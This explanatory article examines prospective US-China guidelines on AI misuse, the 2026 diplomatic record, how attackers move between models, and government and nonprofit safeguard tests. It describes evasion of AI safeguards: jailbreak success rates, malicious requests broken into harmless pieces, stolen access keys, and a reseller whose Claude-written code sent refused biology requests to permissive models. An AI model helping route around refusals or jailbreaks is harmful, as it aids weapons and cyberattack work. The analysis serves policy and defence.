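# Joint US-China safety guidelines on cyber, chemical and biological misuse of AI models

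## What joint guidelines would be, and what the two governments have agreed so far

Joint US-China safety guidelines on AI misuse would be rules, accepted by both governments, that AI models must not help people carry out cyberattacks or make or use chemical or biological weapons. As of early December 2026, the two governments have published no such rules. They have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. In November, President Donald Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" after meeting President Xi Jinping.

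Joint guidelines would set the minimum restrictions and safeguards that both countries would expect of models released by their developers. Either government could ask more of its own companies, and a company could go further than its government asks.

### The terms, and the four parts of a baseline

The guidelines would apply mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers cannot simply leave dangerous knowledge out of these models, because the same knowledge has legitimate uses. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can help an attacker find the same flaws, and the chemistry a model needs to tutor students can also be misused.

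How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases the model. Users reach a hosted model only through a company's servers, where the company can filter requests and answers, keep logs and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and run or alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

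A misuse output is something a model writes or does that materially helps a person carry out a cyberattack or make or use a chemical or biological weapon. The definition includes actions because current models can run programs and operate computers as well as write text. "Materially" refers to uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what they could do with other available means. A model may give a lot of uplift by working out why someone's attempt failed and correcting it, but gives almost none by repeating an encyclopedia entry.

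A safeguard, which officials usually call a "guardrail", is any measure that stops or limits misuse outputs, such as training a model to refuse, filtering, checking customers' identities or monitoring what they do. These measures target non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting for a government, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist group. The term suits diplomats because each government can agree to deny a gang something that it has no intention of denying its own army or intelligence service.

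A working baseline would need a list of restricted outputs, safeguards to enforce the list, tests of whether the safeguards work, and a way for each country to check on the other. For example, the two governments could agree on a single rule that no model may help anyone make a nerve agent.

Whoever drafted the list would first have to decide what the rule covers. A historian writing about the 1995 Tokyo subway attack and a doctor asking how to treat poisoning both come close to the subject, and a rule that blocked them would do considerable harm and provide little protection. Developers would then need safeguards to make their models comply. The guidelines could prescribe particular safeguards or leave the choice to each company.

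Evaluators can test a model by sending it a fixed set of forbidden requests, some plain and some disguised, and counting how many it answers. They can also estimate uplift, the extra help a model gives, by setting people a harmless stand-in task and comparing those who have the model with those who have only a search engine. The governments could use these measurements to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which stricter safeguards apply, so that weaker models would not have to meet them.

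Compliance would be hard to check because neither government is likely to trust test scores reported by the other country's developers. Each side could test the other's publicly available models, or the two could exchange results and report failures. But a good set of test questions is also a guide to what is dangerous, so neither government will be eager to give a detailed one to its rival.

### From Geneva to Beijing

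American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) attributes the nuclear agreement to the Geneva talks and reports that the governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk for two years.

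The nuclear statement is a limited precedent. It showed that the two presidents could agree on a one-sentence rule about AI within six months of their officials' first meeting. But the rule concerned the two states' own arsenals and does not address what a model may tell a member of the public.

Talks restarted with Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had recently exposed major weaknesses in software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations planned a "protocol" of best practices to stop non-state actors from misusing the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

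In diplomacy, a protocol can be a signed agreement with legal force. Bessent seems to have meant something looser, closer to a common procedure, since he used the word alongside "best practices". Accounts of the aim also differ slightly. The newsletter quotes Bessent describing talks "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Halting proliferation means controlling who gets hold of a model, while a list of restricted outputs governs what a model will do for people who already have it. An agreement could contain either without the other, and Bessent's remarks in May don't make clear which the administration wanted.

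Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values on this" and then take them to the world. In his view, there would be no discussions at all if China were ahead in the technology. Under this plan, the United States would export its own standard rather than draft one with China. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote the same week that China would not accept frameworks that the United States defined alone.

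After the visit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on it. The ministry did not give the dialogue's scope or content, and did not address Bessent's protocol or non-state actors. The two accounts of the Beijing summit therefore overlap only on the plan for a dialogue. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of the need to "check brakes before setting off", which would fit a broader agenda than Bessent's.

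Bessent expected talks to begin "within the next four to eight weeks". China did not confirm this, and the first announced session came about eighteen weeks after the visit. The leaders had talked about guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, September 2026), although some websites had reported a signed AI "pact" from Beijing.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

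Chinese officials said little about the talks until they had happened. On September 7, a reporter asked about a possible AI dialogue in the coming weeks, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication on AI. The Xinhua report on the exchange, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026), contains nothing more.

The session took place in New York on Sunday, September 20, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, opposite Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. In its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentions AI only in the headline and the last sentence, where it says the teams also discussed the subject.

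Four days later a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also quotes the ministry as reporting "multiple points of consensus". The examples given are tariffs, the new trade and investment councils and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. AI is covered in a separate sentence that doesn't mention consensus.

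Xi was by then in Washington for a state visit from September 23 to 25. At a meeting with Trump on September 24, he proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as translated in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Of Xi's public remarks in this record, this is the closest to the subject of joint misuse guidelines.

The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. In the same report, Greer said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments".

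The governments then published separate statements. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its statement the next day. Their passages on AI, as ChinaTechNews quotes them, are below.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text (official English) |
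|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
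| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that officials must have worked from a common draft. The differences are small. In the American wording the dialogue already existed in September, while in the Chinese wording the two sides had agreed to create it. The passages also differ on timing, since "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October and "in November" rules one out. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, presumably the session in New York.

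The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. Researchers normally use the term only for systems far beyond human ability, and a guideline that used it in that sense could exclude most of the models people use now. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's own text does not support this claim, since it uses "AI" throughout.

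The omissions the two passages share matter more than their differences. Neither contains the words "misuse", "model", "safeguard" or "test", or Xi's phrase about malicious use. The stated purpose is to exchange views. The only practical commitment is the incident channel, which deals with what happens after something has gone wrong.

Press coverage of the two statements at the time was restrained. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, led with the dialogue and its November date. The Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, reported no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the working-level mechanisms were worth having. It also reported that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding, separate from the AI dialogue, on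 crisis communications between their armed forces.

China said little more in the following weeks. On September 28, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was ready to continue exchanges with the United States through the intergovernmental AI dialogue and other frameworks, and stressed the United Nations' central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, as recorded in Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her answer suggests that another ministry is in charge of the dialogue, possibly the Commerce Ministry, given who had announced the New York session.

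### Where "testing before release" comes from

The idea that the two countries would work together on checking models before companies release them comes from one sentence in a speech Bessent gave on November 10 to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York organization that promotes ties between the countries. The Treasury released the text as prepared for delivery.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes Bessent's sentence in full. He was describing what American officials hoped to discuss, and his words were "expect to exchange". The exchange would cover best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology. Each country would still decide whether and how to test its own models, and neither would have a say over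 the other's releases. The automatically generated summary above the article presents the expectation as definite, stating that the dialogue "will share testing methods".

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the Treasury's text, makes the same point just as tentatively. The Chinese report of the evening, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026) for Xinhua, relays Bessent's remark that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but leaves out the testing of models. It also describes the two countries as "currently establishing" the dialogue, which the White House had announced as established seven weeks earlier.

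Xinhua's short report covered an entire gala dinner, so its omission of testing does not amount to a refusal. However, the September statements don't mention testing either. Only one government, therefore, has said it expects cooperation on testing before release.

### Shenzhen, and what followed

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave NBC afterwards. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and, about what "minimum" would mean, "we didn't get into the definition". Although the headline says the leaders agreed on guardrails, the article acknowledges that an effective framework has yet to be established.

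Trump's other remarks that day make a strict reading of the phrase unlikely. BigGo Finance also reports that he opposed strong regulation of SI and promised not to allow it, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as contrasting. A president can reject broad regulation and still accept a few narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on helping terrorists make weapons. But Trump did not say that this was the minimum they had in mind.

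*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which reproduces the Chinese account of the meeting from Xinhua, does not mention guardrails. In this account, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", while Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua kept the American term "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and used "AI" for Xi's. The two sides agreed to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.

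On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A rule about any military decision would affect much of the daily work of both armed forces, while a rule about major actions would leave most of that work unaffected. Either would go beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account mentions no military agreement. It includes only a general remark by Xi about human control, and Bessent may have been giving his understanding of that same exchange.

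None of this concerns misuse by private individuals. Bessent did touch on such misuse in that interview, arguing that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

Whether the exchange due in November took place is unconfirmed. On November 17, two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming, and said nobody had publicly stated who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. Bessent had said before the meeting that it would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Officials may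 also have met without announcing it.

Trump and Xi next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne lists the remaining tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce as the topics. AI may well come up, as it did at the three earlier meetings, but neither government has announced a text on it for Miami.

### What exists on paper

The two governments have not published any joint text on AI model outputs, such as a list of things that models must refuse or a standard for the safeguards that would make them refuse. There is no public record of the two governments signing an AI agreement in 2026.

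Both governments have announced the dialogue and the incident channel, in separate statements with nearly the same wording. These are the firmest results of the year because each side has publicly committed itself. Four other items have been reported only by American officials: the protocol against non-state actors, the exchange of testing practices, the minimum guardrails and the rule on military decisions. China may accept some or all of them, but its officials have not said so in public, even in Shenzhen, where they had an obvious opportunity to endorse the guardrails and the military rule.

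Of the four parts of a baseline, the announcements mostly concern the last two, tests and checking. The incident channel would help with checking if someone staffs it and decides what counts as an incident. The exchange of best practices would be relevant to tests. On safeguards, there is only a phrase that the person who used it declined to define. Neither side has publicly mentioned a list of restricted outputs, on which the other three parts depend.

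## How uneven safeguards draw misuse to the less restricted system

Each government could restrict its own companies' models without consulting the other. The main argument for acting jointly is displacement, in which malicious users move from a better protected system to a less protected one. Neither country's rules bind the other's developers, and a person with a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location) can often reach models from both countries.

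The damage can also cross borders. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an opinion article for China Daily, Castro (2025) contrasts a faulty self-driving car, which causes local harm, with a model that automates cyberattacks or makes it easy to design a biological or chemical weapon, which endangers people everywhere. Daniel Castro, of the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, recommends that the two countries research and test models together and tell each other about incidents, but he does not go as far as recommending shared rules. Whether shared rules would add anything to these measures depends on how malicious users choose their tools.

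### How an attacker chooses a model

A malicious user with several models to choose from can compare them by a simple formula:

worth = p × v − c

Here v is the value of the help a model could give, which depends on its ability, p is the chance of getting that help despite the safeguards, and c is the downside of trying, including the risk of getting caught. Few criminals calculate this, but the argument holds as long as they drift toward whatever works best for them.

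In this invented example, c is zero. One country's developer has a very capable model with strict safeguards, and the other country's developer has a somewhat weaker model with lenient ones. The user also has an older model on their own computer, which is much weaker but rarely refuses. The last column shows what happens if the second developer becomes as strict as the first.

| Option | v | p | Worth now | Worth if the lenient model's p falls to 5% |
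|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 100 | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Lenient model | 70 | 60% | 42 | 3.5 |
| Older model, already downloaded | 30 | 90% | 27 | 27 |
| **User's best option** | | | **42** | **27** |

The user initially picks the lenient model, so the strict developer could spend heavily to reduce p from 5% to zero without affecting this user.

One country's safeguards still help. If the strict model had also started with a p of 60%, it would have been worth 60, so its developer has cut the user's best option from 60 to 42 by acting alone, and only the lenient model's developer can cut it further.

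When that developer tightens its safeguards, its model's value to the user drops from 42 to 3.5. The user's best option is then the old model, which is still available and worth 27, compared with 5 for the strict model. The agreement therefore reduces the value of the user's best option by 15, and a shared baseline cannot reduce it below the value of the best model outside the agreement.

A fairly modest baseline might therefore provide the whole benefit. Once the lenient model's p falls below about 39%, it is worth less to this user than the old model, so further refusals make no difference to them. Those refusals could still matter for someone who lacks the equipment or skill to run a downloaded model.

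The outside option can also improve. Suppose someone releases a new downloadable model with a v of 60 and a p of 90%. It is worth 54, more than the lenient model ever was, so the agreement no longer restrains this user. Any estimate of what a US-China baseline would achieve is therefore valid only for a limited time.

Besides refusing more requests, a developer can make a model less attractive by raising c, the burden of using it. If identity checks and account bans raised c by 20 for the lenient model, its worth to the user would fall from 42 to 22 and the user would turn to the old model, even though the lenient one refused no more than before. Account bans don't work, however, when the model runs on the user's own machine.

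### Dikes and metal detectors

Economists studied this kind of problem long before AI. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer described public goods for which everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. His example is a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the dike. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising a stretch that is already higher than the neighbors' protects nobody.

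Hirshleifer drew a fairly hopeful conclusion from this. People usually contribute too little to public goods because they can rely on others' contributions. On the island they can't, because one low dike floods everyone, including the resident who built it. So each resident has good reason to match the others if they expect the others to build. On this view, the United States and China would mainly need to reassure each other.

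The model with the weakest safeguards doesn't always attract the most misuse, because it may not be capable enough to help an attacker. An attacker may prefer a more capable model with lenient safeguards to an old model with even weaker ones, as long as the more capable model is available. Attackers could also use models that neither government controls, such as those from other countries and copies that people have already downloaded.

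The best-known evidence on displacement comes from terrorism. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 to examine how attacks changed after each of six government policies. Its statistical model, a vector autoregression, predicted the number of each type of attack from the policies and the recent numbers of every type. The paper found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose.

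An earlier study by William Landes (1978) looked only at hijackings and found that they fell sharply in the three years after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders estimated that terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other complex operations such as kidnappings. If he is right, the detectors changed what terrorists did without reducing the number of major attacks. The public may still have been better off, since a kidnapping usually puts fewer people at risk than the hijacking of a full airliner.

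Criminologists are more skeptical of displacement. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, cite a long line of crime research showing that displacement is "far from inevitable" and depends on the details of the crime. Prevention sometimes even reduces crime in places it did not target, which researchers call diffusion of benefits. The evidence on terrorism is thin. According to a summary of a systematic review from Public Safety Canada, a government department, metal detectors reduce hijackings and may shift terrorists to other methods, but there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures in general.

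Attackers can probably switch between AI models more easily than between types of attack. A group that gives up hijacking for kidnapping needs a new plan and different skills, whereas someone who changes models can paste in the same request. Some people will give up after a refusal, particularly if they were only half serious. Determined people are the main worry, and they are also the most likely to try another model.

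### The commercial penalty for refusing more

Uneven safeguards can also lose stricter developers legitimate customers. Filters block some of these customers, such as a virologist whose questions resemble those of someone planning an attack, and they can switch to a company that refuses less. Turning away criminals loses a company little revenue, because they are few and often pay with stolen cards.

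Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies each earn 100 and neither filters biology questions. A filter costs 2 to run, and customers worth 10 will switch to the other company if it has no filter. A company that installs a filter alone ends up with 88, while its rival rises to 110. If both install one, customers can't switch to an unfiltered rival, and each company earns 98. To avoid helping a terrorist, each company might gladly pay 2 for a filter if the other also installs one, but hesitate to lose 12 by installing one alone.

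This changes Hirshleifer's hopeful conclusion. A government concerned only with attacks has reason to match the other side's safeguards, but one that also wants its companies to win customers has reason to stay a little more lenient. A common minimum would remove most of the commercial disadvantage of stricter safeguards, as long as both countries enforced it and customers did not leave for a company in a third country.

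Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a reseller, rather than a model developer, acted on this incentive. The reseller ran a platform for dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its model Claude. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for high-risk virus research. Anthropic investigated and found that the platform's developer considered the scientists sensitive to such blocks. To keep them happy as customers, the developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

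Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. A test of the new version failed if the service sent Claude a request that Claude would normally reject. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

Anthropic does not allege that the scientists on the platform meant any harm. For the reseller, this was ordinary customer service. The case shows that displacement can happen without a malicious user choosing the less restricted system, because an intermediary business can choose it for its users. It is less informative about how much a developer loses by refusing, since Anthropic did not want these customers.

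Some companies accept the penalty that comes with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says it released recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biology questions. It did so "out of an abundance of caution", because it could no longer rule out that the models would help a skilled user with dangerous research.

### Evidence from the companies' threat reports

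OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on the malicious users they catch. Each company picks cases from its own investigations, and Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". The reports can therefore show that a type of misuse happens, but not how often.

Malicious users almost certainly combine models. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing such reports, and October 2025. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it wrote that it was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. OpenAI also linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed on Claude to an actor OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT the year before. The actor may have moved to Claude after the ban, but Axios, in *Foreign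 adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), took this as a sign that the actor was using both.

People who misuse AI often combine models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. In Anthropic's largest fraud case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps. It used Claude to hold the conversations, a small model from another provider to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model to make the profile pictures. The studio chose a suitable model for each job, as any software company would.

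A user can choose a different model for each task in an attack, so the formula applies to each task separately. Suppose one task looks innocent and another is plainly malicious. The strict model might help with the innocent task 90% of the time, which gives it a value of 90 for that task, and the user would turn to the lenient model only for the malicious one. A shared baseline would then reduce the help available for the malicious task but not for the innocent one. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who worked in much this way. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless individually and probably assembled them elsewhere.

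#### Users who met a refusal

The clearest case of a user working around a refusal involves propaganda, which the guidelines would not cover. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concludes that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

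It is unknown what, if anything, replaced ChatGPT. According to the user's reports, teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Human staff may have written the plan. The campaign reached almost nobody, with single-digit views on its YouTube videos, so its results do not show whether working without ChatGPT made it worse.

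A biology case is closer to the worked example. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had planned risky experiments with a virus over several weeks and thousands of messages. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block that kind of work, but the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in the company's weakest class of models and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and far less than a stronger model would have given.

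This displacement happened within a single company and seems to have done some good. The researcher fell back from a high v to a low one, as the imaginary user falls back from 42 to 27. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards, so its assessment should be treated with some caution, but weaker models do generally give weaker help. Displacement is far more dangerous when the less protected model is nearly as capable as the one that refused.

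#### Users who wanted the best model

Other cases suggest that many malicious users care more about how capable a model is than how rarely it refuses. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried, unsuccessfully, more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Someone who mainly wanted a model that doesn't refuse would have had easier options.

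Google has seen similar demand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes people who use automated sign-ups and intermediary software to get anonymous access to premium models on a large scale, and who abuse free trials to keep the cost down. In one of Anthropic's cases, a political hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties and media entirely on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the computing and the activity appeared under their names. In the formula's terms, the hacker kept v high and pushed c toward zero.

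Users don't always choose a model from their own country either. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts attacking American technology policy. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the groups needed VPNs to use ChatGPT, even though capable Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI calls their choice "ironic" and says it cannot determine the reason. The groups may have wanted more natural English.

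The cases suggest that malicious users start with the most capable model they can get and look elsewhere for help with what it refuses, so only some of their requests are displaced. This also means that a lenient model becomes more attractive as it gets more capable, even if its safeguards stay the same. In the worked example, raising the lenient model's v from 70 to 90 increases its worth from 42 to 54.

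Anthropic argues that Chinese companies are closing this gap partly by copying Claude through distillation, training one model on another's answers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copies. If so, American safeguards protect less as the copying continues. However, Anthropic is describing its competitors, and its figures measure how much they copied, not how many criminals used the resulting models.

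#### How often a Chinese model appears

Chinese models appear surprisingly rarely as a destination for malicious users. The OpenAI cases described here mention DeepSeek twice and Qwen once. One DeepSeek mention is the police-linked user's unconfirmed claim. The other concerns a Chinese-language phishing group that asked ChatGPT about automating its work with DeepSeek. Axios reported that the group wanted to run the automation on DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm whether it went ahead or, if so, which model it used.

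Anthropic's cyber and biology cases do not identify any Chinese model that a user turned to after a refusal. The company does not name the competitor in the reseller case or the more permissive models that followed. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a criminal group with a previously unknown software exploit and was confident that an AI model had helped create it. Google did not believe the model was its own Gemini, but did not say which one it was.

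None of these cases is a confirmed example of a criminal or terrorist switching from an American model to a Chinese one because of the American model's safeguards. The Reuters story in AsiaOne on Bessent's November remark about "dangerous" Chinese models gave no examples either, though Bessent may have had classified information. The public case that misuse moves from American to Chinese models still rests mostly on the logic of the formula and on measured differences between the models' safeguards.

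A model's name can be misleading, so some users who think they have switched to a model from another country may not have. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. A criminal group did the reverse, selling cheap "Claude" access that actually connected customers to a different model.

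The count is also low partly because companies can see only the misuse of their own models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, made this point about an earlier Anthropic study of 832 malicious accounts, saying that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The study was large, with 13,873 observations of malicious activity according to Anthropic, but even a larger sample of Claude users would not include attackers who had left Claude altogether.

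Investigators occasionally detect such users before they switch to another model. A consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, which then installed it with a model that runs on the service's own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledged that the ban had no effect on the finished system. If the consultant had used a local model from the start, Anthropic would have had no account to ban and no case to report. If malicious users moved to downloaded models in large numbers, the companies might well mistake the move for a decline in misuse.

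## How American and Chinese models compare in safeguard tests

In most published tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI are the hardest to misuse. Chinese models usually refuse plainly malicious requests, but they comply far more often once the tester applies pressure. Some American models are also easy to misuse, so safeguards can differ as much between companies as between countries.

### How a safeguard test works

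Evaluators first make harmful requests plainly and record the share that the model refuses, called its direct refusal rate. They then repeat the test using jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A grader, often another AI model, decides whether each answer complied.

A separate ability test measures what the model can do, usually on simulated tasks such as breaking into a practice network. In the formula for an attacker's choice of model, the refusal tests estimate p, the chance of getting help, and the ability test estimates v, the value of that help.

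How much a model could help an attacker depends on both how often it answers harmful requests and how capable it is. Suppose model A answers 60% of harmful requests under pressure but can solve only 10% of the ability tasks, while model B answers 15% and can solve 80%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated chance of useful help of 6% for A and 12% for B. By this estimate, model B is twice as useful to an attacker despite its much better safeguards. The estimate is rough, partly because a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse.

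The result also depends on how often the tester may try. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

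1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt to bypass a model's safeguards has about a 6.7% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 50%. A developer and a critic could therefore correctly report different failure rates for the same model, 7% per attempt and 50% over ten attempts.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek and GLM

The best-known comparison is a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. It covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

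Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This is no reason to reject the figures, but the US government had an interest in the results, and the DeepSeek models tested have since been replaced.

When CAISI turned to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, it published results on ability and cost but none on safeguards. To combine scores from many tests, it treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

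1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the θ and δ that best fitted all the results, then looked up when the leading American models had reached V4 Pro's ability. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind them, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the tests that DeepSeek chose and reported itself, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public.

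FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, tested V4 Pro on DeepSeek's own hosted service. The model refused every harmful request made directly but complied 98–100% of the time under pressure (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities and safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. To test the safeguards, CAISI used 30 cyber requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. It sent the requests first without a jailbreak, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times.

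CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit development tasks, which involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The model never refused, although the tasks could run to 300 steps. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request is not overtly malicious. However, a model that always refused exploit development would also refuse to help legitimate security researchers.

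In biology, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than the American models but more than the other Chinese models in the test. It also gave more detailed answers than the American models. The graders scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident wrong answer would have counted against GLM-5.2 as much as a correct one. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed in both biology and cyber.

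GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models did. Hijacking is when an outsider plants instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. This resistance protects the model's user from attackers but does not stop a malicious user.

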